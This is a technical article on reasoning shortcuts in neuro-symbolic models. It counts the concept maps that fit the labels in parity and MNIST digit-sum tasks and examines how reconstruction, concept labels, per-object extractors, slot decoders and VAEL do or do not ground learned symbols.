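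However, fewer surviving maps doesn't necessarily mean better concepts. If a surviving map is chosen uniformly at random, a given true vector in S_y is equally likely to map to any vector in S_y, with or without the penalty, so the expected concept accuracy is the same in both cases. For parity, each bit is right half of the time, which is no better than guessing. Training doesn't choose maps uniformly, so the accuracy of a real run may differ. But if reconstruction improves concept accuracy on such a task, the improvement must come from which maps training tends to select, because the average over the surviving maps doesn't change.

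### Three-bit parity

The parity task is small enough to write out. The label is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. So

S_0 = {000, 011, 101, 110}  and  S_1 = {001, 010, 100, 111}

Labels alone allow 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings between concept vectors. Adding reconstruction reduces the count to 4! · 4! = 576, of which 575 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps 000 with 011 and leaves the other six vectors unchanged. Another flips the first two bits of every vector.

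In the toy experiment from their short paper, Marconato and colleagues trained two small networks on this task, one to encode the three true bits into learned bits and one to decode the learned bits. DeepProbLog derived the label. They publish confusion matrices for a model trained on labels alone and for one also trained with the reconstruction term. Both models reached an optimum, and the second also rebuilt its input, but neither had learned the correct bits.

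The experiment is about as favourable to reconstruction as possible. The input has no style, the decoder has only eight vectors to tell apart, and the training data contain all of them. The experiment reports one example of each kind, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

The symmetry of the initial weights limits how often training can find the correct bits. Of the 576 maps, 24 only reorder the bits or flip some of them, because there are 6 orders and, for each order, 4 ways to flip either none or two of the bits. If every bit has separate output units for 0 and 1, all 24 maps correspond to rearrangements of the same weights, and training reaches them with equal probability. The correct map is one of the 24, so on average at most 1 run in 24, or about 4 per cent, ends with the correct bits, however good the reconstruction.

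### MNIST-EvenOdd

The formulas don't cover most practical tasks, because the training data are incomplete and the extractor often uses the same network for each object. MNIST-EvenOdd has both properties. It uses only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. The sums are 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8 for the even digits, and 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9 for the odd digits. Each set of four sums gives eight pairs if the digits appear in both orders.

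With a per-object extractor, one map α from digits to digits describes the concepts. It has to satisfy

α(0) + α(6) = 6, α(2) + α(8) = 10, α(4) + α(6) = 10, α(4) + α(8) = 12

and the corresponding four equations for the odd digits. The solution below is worked out by hand, and it differs from the count in the paper.

Let α(8) = t. The fourth equation gives α(4) = 12 − t, the third then gives α(6) = t − 2, the first gives α(0) = 8 − t, and the second gives α(2) = 10 − t. All five values must lie between 0 and 9, which requires t ≥ 3 for α(4) and t ≤ 8 for α(0). This leaves six solutions.

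| α(8) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 become | Digits that share a symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | none (the correct map) |
| 7 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 2 and 6, 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 0 and 6, 2 and 8 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 0 and 8 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | none |

On the odd side, with α(9) = u, the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 become 10 − u, 12 − u, u − 4, u − 2 and u. Here 4 ≤ u ≤ 9, which again gives six solutions. The two sides share no digits, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 maps in total, including the correct one.

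Marconato and colleagues give the count as 7 × 7. They exclude 0, 1 and 3 as values of α(8) and keep the other seven, but 3 is valid, and two of the values they keep are impossible. α(8) = 2 would require α(4) = 10, and α(8) = 9 would require α(0) = −1. Takemura and colleagues enumerated the same task by computer and found 35 shortcuts, or 36 maps including the correct one.

Now require that different digits get different symbols. On the even side, only t = 8 and t = 3 qualify, and on the odd side only u = 9 and u = 4. The choice t = 3 gives the even digits the symbols 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the odd digits have to give those up and use u = 4. Two maps remain, the correct one and a complete exchange of even and odd digits:

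0 ↔ 5, 1 ↔ 6, 2 ↔ 7, 3 ↔ 8, 4 ↔ 9

The exchange adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from every other digit. Each training pair contains one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or above, so the changes cancel and the sum stays the same. The published count omits the value α(8) = 3, which belongs to this exchange. Takemura and colleagues likewise find exactly one shortcut among the one-to-one maps.

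This exchange is hard to exclude by other unsupervised means. It turns each training pair of even digits into a pair of odd digits with the same sum, so 0+6 becomes 5+1 and 4+8 becomes 9+3. If all training pairs are equally common, it preserves the frequency of every digit and every pair, so a prior with the true frequencies wouldn't exclude it. Checking two symbols at a time wouldn't reveal it either, because it works only if all five exchanges are made at once.

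Although the exchange gets every digit wrong, it predicts some unseen sums correctly. The sum is correct for any pair with one digit below 5 and one digit of at least 5, which covers 50 of the 100 ordered pairs. The sums for the other 50 are off by 10, so 0+1 becomes 5+6 = 11. Of the 84 pairs that never occur in training, the model gets 34 right.

All this assumes that single digits have different symbols. As the previous section explained, Proposition 6 guarantees only that different training pairs get different codes. Requiring this for all 16 ordered pairs leaves 4 of the 36 maps, again by hand calculation. The two additional maps are

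- the odd digits correct, and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 sent to 4, 6, 8, 2, 4, which gives 0 and 8 the same symbol
- 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 sent to 5, 7, 9, 1, 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 sent to 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, which gives 3 and 5 the same symbol

A decoder that reads both symbols together can rebuild all the training images under either map, so reconstruction leaves three shortcuts. Only one remains if the decoder draws each digit from its own symbol, because it then can't rebuild all the images under either map.

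On two other digit tasks, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, giving every digit its own symbol removes every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues counted the maps for several tasks from a benchmark suite, first without restrictions and then requiring each output to have its own symbol.

| Task | Shortcuts among all maps | Shortcuts among one-to-one maps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
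| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |

MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. These sums fix 0 and 1 directly. The digits 2, 3 and 4 can instead be mapped to 3, 2 and 3, or to 4, 1 and 2, but both alternatives assign two digits to the same symbol. If each digit must be perfectly reconstructed from its own symbol, only the correct map remains. MNIST-XOR has only two symbols, so its one shortcut must be to swap them, and reconstruction does not rule this out.

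The results are worse for tasks with more concepts. For CLE4EVR, where the label depends on whether two objects match in colour, shape and material, Takemura and colleagues found 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts. For BDD-OIA, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000. They encoded these two tasks with only a handful of synthetic samples, so a full training set could exclude many of these shortcuts. The search took about a third of a second for each digit task, although the general problem is hard. For a small task, a modeller can therefore find the best that reconstruction could achieve before building a decoder.

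### What concept labels and per-object extractors remove

A label for a concept vector fixes where the map must send it. In the setting of the counting formulas, suppose that the training data include concept labels for ν_y different vectors in each class S_y. The labelled vectors no longer have a choice. Marconato and colleagues derive

N(labels + concept labels) = Π_y |S_y|^(|S_y| − ν_y)

N(labels + concept labels + reconstruction) = Π_y (|S_y| − ν_y)!

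For parity, these give the following numbers of maps:

| Labelled vectors per class | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction makes each label more useful, because no other vector can then use the labelled vector's code, but it barely reduces the number of labels needed for certainty. In the case of eight vectors, that number falls from eight to six, because the last vector in each class gets the one code still free. In general, reconstruction saves one labelled vector per class. MNIST-Addition would still need labels for 81 of its 100 pairs, and parity with k bits would need 2ᵏ − 2, which is 1,022 for ten bits. Marconato and colleagues describe the requirement as linear in the number of concept combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

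These are worst-case numbers for an extractor that can treat every vector separately. A real network generalises from one labelled vector to others, so a few labels may have a larger effect than the formula predicts.

Restricting the extractor has a much larger effect. If the same network reads each bit separately, a single map α from {0, 1} to {0, 1} describes all three concepts, and two training examples determine it:

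α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0, so α(0) = 0

α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(1) = 1, so α(1) = 1

Only the correct map survives, even without a decoder. The longer 2023 paper tested this by training three neuro-symbolic systems without reconstruction until each had 30 runs with near-optimal label likelihood. All 30 runs of each system learned a shortcut with a joint extractor, but none did with the restricted extractor.

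Using the same network for each bit matters as much as reading the bits separately. With three different networks, one per bit, each could flip its own bit, and any two flips cancel in the parity, so four maps remain. With an even number of bits, a shared network can also learn a shortcut, since flipping every bit doesn't change the parity. Incomplete data can leave shortcuts even with a shared network, as in MNIST-EvenOdd.

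In MNIST-Addition with all pairs, by contrast, a shared network is enough to identify the digits. A pair of equal digits gives α(d) + α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d for every digit. The very large counts in the earlier table apply only to extractors that read both digits together. When a task has separable objects and complete data, a per-object extractor can in theory identify the correct concepts, which reconstruction can't do. This kind of extractor is harder to use on a street scene, where the concepts are properties of one image and there is no obvious way to divide it into 21 parts.

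Combining the restrictions reduces the number of labels needed. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a per-object extractor needs labels for one even and one odd digit, because the value of one digit determines the values of all the others of the same parity. Marconato and colleagues used 4 and 9. If reconstruction also distinguishes all ten digits, a label for any one digit is enough, since the only remaining shortcut gets every digit wrong. If it distinguishes only the pairs, a label for an even digit is still enough, but a label for an odd digit also allows the map that gives 0 and 8 the same symbol. Labels for 4 and 9 worked less reliably than the equations suggest, as the scores reported later show.

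Takemura and colleagues give general bounds for one-to-one maps. With r symbols and k shortcuts, identifying the correct map takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Labelling every symbol on which the valid maps disagree is always enough. The bounds assume that someone can choose each symbol to label after seeing the earlier answers, so randomly chosen labels may be less efficient.

### Renaming the concepts after training

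A model that permutes its concepts keeps all the information, so relabelling its output can correct the error exactly. Relabelling cannot correct a model that merges 2 and 3, because that model has lost the distinction between them. Reconstruction is therefore useful even if permutations remain, because it replaces uncorrectable errors with correctable ones. How useful it is depends on how hard it is to find the right relabelling.

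A permutation of single symbols is easy to correct. In the even-odd exchange, a person could look at a few images that the extractor labels "3", see that they are all 8s, and rename the symbol. Nine such checks correct the whole model, because the tenth symbol gets the remaining name. The correction also applies to digit pairs that never occurred in training, so 0+1 gives 1 again. Exchanged positions are just as easy to fix. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that a model for adding two digits might use the symbols meant for the left digit to describe the right one, and vice versa. Swapping the two groups of symbols corrects this.

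Most permutations of whole vectors cannot be corrected one bit at a time. For example, one parity shortcut exchanges 000 with 011 and leaves the other six vectors unchanged. The second and third learned bits are then each right for six of the eight vectors. Someone who checked each bit separately would find 75 per cent accuracy for these two and might well conclude that the extractor was slightly noisy. Flipping the second bit would lower its accuracy to 25 per cent. Whether the bit needs flipping depends on the other two, so the correction has to work on all three at once. Of the 576 maps that survive reconstruction, only the 24 that reorder or flip bits can be repaired bit by bit. The other 552 need a lookup table over complete vectors.

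Such a table has an entry for every concept vector, and filling them in takes the same labels that would have prevented the permutation during training, up to 2ᵏ − 2 of them for k-bit parity. For BDD-OIA, most of the table would have to stay empty, because most concept vectors never occur in training. A vector that first appears after deployment has no entry, and it may not be possible to infer one from the entries for similar vectors.

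Until someone builds that table, the individual concepts have no stable meaning. A new rule or an explanation that uses only the second bit would be wrong for some inputs. If the permutation preserves the label of every possible vector, as in parity, the model's predictions are still right everywhere, and someone who only wants the label can ignore the problem. But it matters to anyone who wants to read the concepts or use them under different rules, and those uses are a large part of the reason for having concepts.

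A modeller can use the decoder to find the right name for each symbol without labelled images. They feed it one symbol at a time, keep the style code fixed, and look at the image it produces. If the symbol "3" produces an 8, that symbol needs a new name. The same method works for whole vectors, but it soon becomes impractical because each vector needs its own picture. The method also relies on the decoder taking the digit's identity from the symbol rather than from the style code.

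## When the input can be rebuilt without good concepts

Proposition 6 rules out merged digits only if the style code z carries no information about the digit (assumption A3), and the loss doesn't enforce this. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained three neuro-symbolic systems on MNIST-EvenOdd with a reconstruction loss as the only remedy. All three had a concept collapse score of 0.70, so their extractors used only three of the ten digit symbols. Under A3, any map that fits the training sums and allows perfect reconstruction uses at least nine. Either the decoders rebuilt the images badly, or they got the digits' identity from a source other than the symbols. The experiment doesn't show which, but a decoder can rebuild images without good symbols in several ways.

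### Digit identity in the style code

One map with three symbols sends 0, 1, 5 and 6 to "3", sends 2, 3, 7 and 8 to "5", and sends 4 and 9 to "7". All the training sums remain correct. For example, 4+8 becomes 7+5. When the decoder receives "3" and "3", the images could show 0+6, 6+0, 1+5 or 5+1, so the symbols alone don't determine what to draw. But the encoder can use two bits of z to record which of the four pairs it received. The same is true of "5" and "5". For the other half of the training pairs, one bit is enough, because "7" and "5" can only mean 4+8 or 9+3.

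On average, z has to hold 1.5 bits per pair in addition to the handwriting. The decoder in the 2023 implementation has 20 real-valued inputs that are probably the style code, and they can hold far more than that. With those 1.5 bits in z, the label loss is at its minimum and the penalty is as low as with correct digits, so changing the penalty weight η makes no difference.

Trained models may rebuild the input without good concepts, but this is an inference, since neither the 2023 nor the 2025 experiments isolated the effect. It is plausible because z gets cleaner gradients than the discrete concepts and may therefore learn to distinguish the digits first.

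Making z shorter is not a reliable fix, because the number of coordinates is a poor measure of capacity. A single precise number such as 3.27 can encode both a digit (3) and a slant (0.27). A KL term encourages noise in z, which limits how much z can hold.

The KL term may favor correct symbols only slightly. Suppose the extractor merges 2 and 3, and the encoder sets one style coordinate to +1 for a 2 and −1 for a 3, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The decoder can then distinguish them with about 3 errors in 100,000. By the KL formula for Gaussian codes, this adds 1.42 nats to the loss for every 2 or 3, or 0.28 nats averaged over ten equally common digits. The plain penalty does not apply to information in c, so correct symbols now give a total loss that is lower by 0.28 nats. In the earlier example with a simple pixel-wise decoder, merging the two digits without any hint in z raised the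 loss by about 14 nats.

A larger KL weight widens the gap, but it doesn't specifically penalize digit identity. Once the extractor has merged the symbols, each nat of identity information in z reduces pixel error by roughly 50 nats, probably more than a nat about most details of handwriting does. So as the weight rises, the encoder is likely to drop slant and stroke width first and identity last. The images get worse well before digit identity moves into the symbols.

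A modeller can at least check for the problem without concept labels by decoding one symbol with style codes taken from twenty different images. If the decoder draws "3" sometimes as a 2 and sometimes as a 3, the style code z holds the information that distinguishes the two digits. Feeding the decoded images back into the extractor wouldn't reveal this, because the extractor assigns the symbol "3" to both digits.

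### Information hidden in the probabilities

If the decoder receives concept probabilities instead of sampled symbols, the missing information can be in the concept output itself. Research on concept bottleneck models calls this leakage. These models predict a set of human-labelled concepts and pass them to a second trained network, which predicts the label. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurs when the model passes on soft values without rounding them to 0 or 1, because the soft values preserve some of the structure of the input. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

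I(Y; ĉ | c)

which is the mutual information between the label and the soft concepts ĉ once the hard concepts c are known. In DeepProbLog the rules are fixed and can't learn to exploit such values, but the decoder is a trained network and can. The matching quantity for reconstruction would be I(X; ĉ | c), the information about the image that the exact probabilities add to the most likely symbols.

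The label loss hardly penalizes an extractor for encoding details of the input in small probabilities. Suppose the extractor gives 2s and 3s the same most likely symbol, "3", but assigns "8" a probability of one in a thousand for a 2 and one in a million for a 3. This adds at most about 0.001 nats to the label loss. A decoder that receives the probabilities has to amplify a difference of about 0.001, which requires large weights. If it receives log-probabilities instead, the difference is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and even a small network can use it.

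One of the three systems in the 2023 experiments can similarly predict the label without good concepts. It uses the Semantic Loss, which penalizes predictions that violate the rules. Marconato and colleagues implemented the system with an extra network of 50 hidden units that predicts the label from the concepts' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities). They think this network's flexibility is probably why remedies other than concept labels didn't help the system.

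Passing hard symbols to the decoder closes this channel but causes the gradient problems described earlier. The equivalent step in concept bottleneck models is to give the label predictor only binarised concepts, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc information bottleneck. Using hard symbols can also reduce performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models let the label predictor bypass the concepts, and that restricting it to the concepts in these models can make its predictions substantially worse.

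Hard symbols can still carry unintended information wherever the rules don't determine their values. For example, if the rule is that a car stops for a pedestrian or a red light, every frame with a red light is labelled "stop" whatever the value of "pedestrian". If the style code z is too small to hold the lighting conditions, an extractor that reads the whole scene can switch "pedestrian" on at night and off by day in those frames, which lowers the pixel error without changing the label loss. This too is an inference, but it suggests that no size of style code is safe in general, because a code that is too large can absorb the concepts and one that is too small forces style information into them.

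*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) goes further and trains no label predictor, so the scores of two classes can differ only through concepts that belong to one class and not the other. Neuro-symbolic models already have this protection for their labels because their rules are fixed. The decoder can't be protected in the same way because nobody can write down by hand how each concept changes the pixels.

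### Decoders that ignore the concepts

A decoder may also stop using the concepts altogether. If its output doesn't depend on c, the reconstruction loss is the same for every concept vector, so it gives the extractor no useful signal until the decoder starts to use c again. Until then, the reconstruction part of the model is an ordinary autoencoder trained alongside the label loss.

With a large style code, even a simple decoder can rebuild the input without good concepts. An autoregressive decoder can do this without any style code. The true top half of a digit leaves little uncertainty about which digit it is, so the symbol helps only with the first few predictions.

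Object-centric learning has run into the same difficulty. Its models represent an image as a set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) warns that high-capacity decoders may neglect the slots and predict each image patch from the true earlier patches. It cites a fix by Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, who change the order in which the decoder predicts the patches. The decoder then can't depend on one fixed set of neighbours, and the slots become useful for more of the patches.

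The order wouldn't matter for a perfect decoder, because the conditional log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole image in any order. The benefit must come from how imperfect decoders learn. It may well carry over to discrete symbols, but the experiments on reasoning shortcuts described here didn't use such decoders.

The other option is a weaker decoder with no direct access to the rest of the image. This makes the decoder depend on its code, but *Semantic Slots* notes that it also forces the slots to store absolute positions. A neuro-symbolic model would have to store these positions in its style code, which would then need to be larger. Research on image quality has instead moved toward stronger decoders. *QASA* (2026), a paper on slot attention, lists autoregressive and diffusion decoders among the main developments since the original method. Anyone who uses a recent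 decoder to improve a concept extractor should therefore check that the decoder's output changes when the symbols change.

### When the concepts explain few pixels

The digit class determines most of what the decoder has to draw in an MNIST image, but a concept may determine almost none of what it has to draw in a photograph. Suppose a traffic light covers 250 pixels of a 1280 × 720 frame and the decoder confuses red with green, with an error of 0.5 at each of those pixels. The squared error is 250 · 0.25 = 62.5. A brightness error of 0.01 across the whole frame would be too small to notice, but its squared error is larger, at 921,600 · 0.0001, or about 92.

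A perfect decoder would remove both errors, but a real one has limited capacity and stops well short of the minimum.

Some concepts have no appearance of their own. BDD-OIA includes "road clear" and "no left lane", which describe the absence of something. It also has separate concepts for a green light and a green light for turning left, which may look the same apart from their position. The concept "follow" means following the traffic ahead, but a single frame doesn't show whether that traffic is moving. Reconstruction does little to favor the correct values of such concepts, so the rules have to determine them. The rules can do this for "road clear" because they define it as the opposite of "obstacle".

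Marconato and colleagues argue in their survey that reconstruction works only if the concepts correspond to distinct and separable visual features, as digits do. To reconstruct a pedestrian, a model has to isolate the person from the background, and they say it would need bounding boxes or segmentation masks as well as raw pixels to do this. They conclude that reconstruction is impractical for tasks with complex real-world inputs.

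The requirement seems right, but the conclusion comes from an argument, not a test. The same survey, revised in August 2026, lists reconstruction as not evaluated on BDD-OIA or on the Kandinsky and Clevr tasks, which use much simpler scenes. The claim about raw pixels is also probably too strong, since slot-based models try to separate objects without boxes or masks.

### Crops and pretrained features

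The most direct fix is to reconstruct each object from its own crop. A traffic light that fills 0.03 per cent of the frame may fill most of its crop, so its colour becomes a large part of the error. However, cropping requires knowing where each object is. Per-object extractors need the same information, and the survey notes that, for them, true bounding boxes are seldom available and automatic detectors can add noise.

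A detector may also ground the concepts in place of reconstruction, because many detectors learn from labelled examples of people, cars and traffic lights. If the detector identifies which crop contains a person, the model already has most of what it needs to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. Any improvement in the concepts would be partly due to those labels, so a fair test would need a baseline that uses the detector without the decoder. Crops also don't help with "road clear" or "no left lane", because there is no object to crop.

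Another option is to reconstruct features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. *QASA* reports that this change helped DINOSAUR, an object-centric model, scale better to real images. *Semantic Slots* reports that reconstructing self-supervised features with a transformer decoder gave better decompositions of real scenes. These features are learned without labels and can leave out much of the texture that a pixel decoder has to reproduce.

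Reconstruction would be easy to try on BDD-OIA. The 2023 model takes a vector of 2,048 features from pretrained networks as input, rather than pixels, so a decoder with a few fully connected layers could reconstruct it. Whether this would improve the concepts is unknown.

Using a pretrained network's features as the reconstruction target can have two problems. The features may represent red and green lights almost identically, for instance if the network was trained to ignore colour changes. Merging the two then barely affects the reconstruction error, because the target barely distinguishes them. Small objects also still make up little of the target. A network that divides the same frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels produces 3,600 patches, and a small traffic light may occupy only one of them.

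### Decoders that draw one object at a time

Slot-based models try to find the objects themselves. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method, Slot Attention. A network first turns the image into N feature vectors, and the model draws K initial slots at random from a learned Gaussian. Repeated attention steps then assign the features to slots and update each slot. In the additive version, a decoder h turns each slot s_k into one object, and the reconstruction is

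x̂ = Σ_k h(s_k)

*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) combines a related decoder with task labels. It models the image as a mixture of Gaussians with one component per slot and trains the object representation to explain both the image and the symbolic label.

If the separation works, the background can have its own slot, so the other slots don't have to store it. Each object's code also affects only its own part of the picture, which would exclude the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcuts in which the decoder decodes one digit's symbol differently depending on another digit's symbol.

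But a slot is a continuous vector, and if the decoder draws objects directly from their slots, reconstruction does not constrain the symbols. Suppose a classifier assigns each digit a symbol based on its slot. Reconstruction requires the slots to distinguish a 2 from a 3, but the classifier can give both the same symbol without increasing the reconstruction loss. The whole slot acts as a style code that contains the digit's identity. For reconstruction to constrain the symbols, the decoder would have to draw each object from its symbol and a limited style code.

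Work on pose suggests one way to limit that code. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) explains that standard slots tend to mix an object's identity with its position, scale and rotation. Invariant Slot Attention (2023) gives each slot its own coordinate frame, which removes the pose from the slot, so the decoder needs the pose as a separate input. If a fixed geometric operation applied the pose to a drawing made from the symbol, the pose values could shift or rotate a 3 but couldn't change it into a 2. This extension to discrete symbols is an inference, and it covers only part of the problem, because stroke width, clothing and lighting aren't part of pose.

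Identifiability theory asks when a low reconstruction error guarantees that the slots match the true objects. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) requires each inferred slot to capture one and only one true object. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) states the condition for an autoencoder that minimises the reconstruction error. Let z_1, …, z_K be the true object vectors, and let ĥ_k(z) be the k-th inferred slot. The autoencoder identifies the slots if

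ĥ_k(z) = h_k(z_π(k)) for every k

where π is a permutation of the objects and each h_k is smooth with a smooth inverse. Each slot then contains everything about one object and nothing about the others, but the order of the slots and the coding inside each slot remain arbitrary.

Identifying the slots would help substantially with grounding concepts, but it would not be enough. It would justify passing each slot separately to a per-object extractor, which is enough to identify the digits in MNIST-Addition with all digit pairs. The second paper also defines compositional generalisation, where an autoencoder that identifies the slots on the training combinations also does so on all other combinations. This would help with the unseen combinations that Proposition 6 leaves unconstrained. However, both definitions concern continuous object vectors and place no condition on a classifier that turns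 a slot into a symbol, so the classifier can still merge symbols or permute them in ways that preserve the labels.

Existing models may not meet the condition anyway. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* observes that no object-centric method explicitly optimises for the compositional structure that the paper's theory requires. It suggests that leading models store information about several objects in each slot, but their segmentations still look accurate because the decoder ignores the extra information. A concept classifier reading the slot might use it. The symbol for one digit could then depend on the other digit, which would again allow the shortcuts that a per-object extractor was meant to exclude.

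Stronger regularisation may not remove the surplus. In *Meta-probabilistic Modeling*, the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the inferred segmentation matches the true objects, fell sharply as regularisation increased. Clean segmentations are therefore weak evidence of good concepts. A more direct test would be to change one object in an image and check whether the symbols for the others stay the same.

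## Generative models that put a logic program inside an autoencoder

The decoder is an essential part of a generative neuro-symbolic model, whereas a model trained with a reconstruction penalty can discard its decoder after training. The generative model samples symbols and a style, decodes both into an image, and derives the label from the symbols. Training maximises the joint probability of image and label, p(x, y), instead of p(y | x), so the main objective already contains a reconstruction term. The trained model can also generate images from symbols, for example an image of two digits that sum to 12.

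Label-preserving permutations survive here too, so something other than reconstruction has to connect each symbol with its name.

### Latplan and the InfoGAN clusters

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2018) introduced Latplan, which solves tasks such as sliding-tile puzzles from pictures alone. An autoencoder with a Gumbel-softmax code compresses each picture into a list of bits, and pairs of pictures from before and after a move show which changes to the bits are possible. A standard planner then searches for a path from the start picture to the goal picture, and the decoder turns each step back into a picture. The bits don't need names, and reordering or flipping them does no harm, because the system takes its action rules from the same bits and the user only sees pictures. If the rules were written in advance, the order and meaning of the bits would matter,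 since a rule about the empty square has to refer to particular bits.

Topan, Rolnick and Si did need names in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021). SATNet is a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples, and the task was to solve Sudoku boards given as pictures, without labels for the digits. They first trained an InfoGAN on the digit images. In an InfoGAN, a generator produces an image from a categorical code and random noise, a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and a third is trained to recover the code from the generated image. An InfoGAN therefore goes from code to image and back, the reverse of an autoencoder. On handwritten digits, the code values match the digit classes fairly well after training, so the third network can sort real digits into groups.

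The groups are numbered arbitrarily, however, and the rules of Sudoku don't determine which digit each group represents. Swapping all the 3s and 8s in a valid grid gives another valid grid, and so does any of the 9! = 362,880 ways to rename the digits. That information has to come from the training solutions, which give the empty cells as ordinary digits. If the eight pictures in a row belong to eight different groups and the solution puts a 7 in the empty cell, the ninth group must be the 7s.

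### How VAEL works

*VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) places a logic program between the encoder and decoder of a variational autoencoder. A person writes the program's rules in ProbLog, a logic language whose facts have probabilities.

For two-digit MNIST images, the encoder reads the whole 28 × 56 picture and outputs a Gaussian distribution over 23 real numbers. Fifteen of them form the symbolic part, z_sym, and the other eight form the subsymbolic part, which is the style code z. A small network turns z_sym into 20 probabilities, one for each fact of the form digit(img, 1, 3), which means that the image has a 3 in position 1. The ten facts about one position exclude each other. The program has a single rule:

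add(img, Z) :- digit(img, 1, Y1), digit(img, 2, Y2), Z is Y1 + Y2.

Each of the 100 possible worlds contains one fact for each position. VAEL computes the label's probability from these worlds in the same way as DeepProbLog.

VAEL then samples one world ω with the Gumbel-softmax. The decoder receives this world as 20 numbers, along with the eight numbers of the style code. It doesn't receive z_sym, whose 15 real numbers could act as a second style code. The symbolic part can therefore affect the picture only through the sampled world, although at a high temperature this world is a mixture and can carry extra information.

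The objective to maximise is

L(θ, φ) = E[ log p(x | z, ω) ] + E[ log p(y | z_sym) ] − KL( q(z_sym, z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

where q is the encoder's Gaussian, φ stands for the encoder's weights and θ for the rest. The first term rewards good reconstruction. VAEL assumes Laplace noise on the pixels, which makes this the absolute error instead of the squared error, up to constants. The second term is the log-probability that the program gives to the correct label, averaged over draws of z_sym. The KL term applies the usual standard normal prior to both parts of the code.

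The model in effect learns its own prior over the digits, because no term in the objective sets one and their distribution comes from passing a standard normal z_sym through the small network. As explained earlier, a learned prior can cancel the advantage of separating two digits if the decoder is flexible enough and all terms have equal weight.

In theory, the three terms have equal weight, so there is no penalty weight η to choose. But Misino and colleagues tuned the weights, and the best setting for MNIST was 0.1 for reconstruction, 0.00001 for the KL term and 1 for the label. The weighted sum is no longer a lower bound on log p(x, y), and its reconstruction weight serves the same purpose as η. The tiny KL weight also barely penalizes the style code for storing digit identity. One nat of information in z adds 0.00001 to the loss, while reducing reconstruction error by one nat lowers the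 loss by 0.1, which is 10,000 times as much.

### VAEL's results

The first data set has 64,400 images of two MNIST digits, each labeled with the sum of its digits. The second, Mario, has 6,720 pictures that each show a game character on a 3 × 3 grid before and after one step, labeled with the direction of the step. The baseline is CCVAE, a variational autoencoder that ties part of its code directly to the label and uses no rules.

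Label accuracy is the share of sums or directions that the model predicts correctly. To measure generative accuracy, the model generates a picture and a label together, and a separate classifier classifies each half of the picture. The picture counts as correct if the two results together give the generated label.

| Data set | Model | Reconstruction loss | Label accuracy | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
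| Two-digit MNIST | CCVAE | 1,549 | 52.8% | 51.4% |
| Two-digit MNIST | VAEL | 1,542 | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| Mario | CCVAE | 43,461 | 100% | 0% |
| Mario | VAEL | 42,734 | 97.7% | 81.4% |

On MNIST, the reconstruction losses differ by less than half a per cent, although the label accuracies differ by 32 points. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that the total loss is a poor indicator of whether the model has learned the right symbols.

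On Mario, CCVAE predicts every direction correctly and draws the background, but it never draws the character. The character covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the loss, which is less than 2 per cent higher than VAEL's. The previous section described this failure as a risk for traffic lights, and here it happened in a trained model. VAEL usually avoids it, but its generative accuracy on Mario has a standard deviation of 30 points across repeated runs, so some runs probably did much worse than the average.

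VAEL also needs less data than CCVAE. With 10 training images per digit pair, VAEL gets 44.5 per cent of the sums right. CCVAE gets 12.1 per cent with 100 images per pair, which is barely better than always answering 9, the most common sum. In a task with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, CCVAE needed about 2,500 images per pair to match what VAEL reached with 10.

These gaps mostly reflect the addition rule, which VAEL has and CCVAE lacks. Misino and colleagues acknowledge that VAEL becomes CCVAE if its program contains only the label. They would have had to train the same encoder and program without the decoder to measure the decoder's contribution. That model would be close to DeepProbLog, which they describe as a special case of VAEL but don't include in the comparison.

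### Do VAEL's symbols mean what they should?

Label accuracy doesn't settle this question because it measures only whether the sums are correct. If VAEL's errors on the two digits were independent, 84.8 per cent correct sums would correspond to about 92 per cent correct digits. But one encoder reads both digits together, so it can learn any of the label-preserving maps counted earlier, and it could reach the same score while getting almost every digit wrong.

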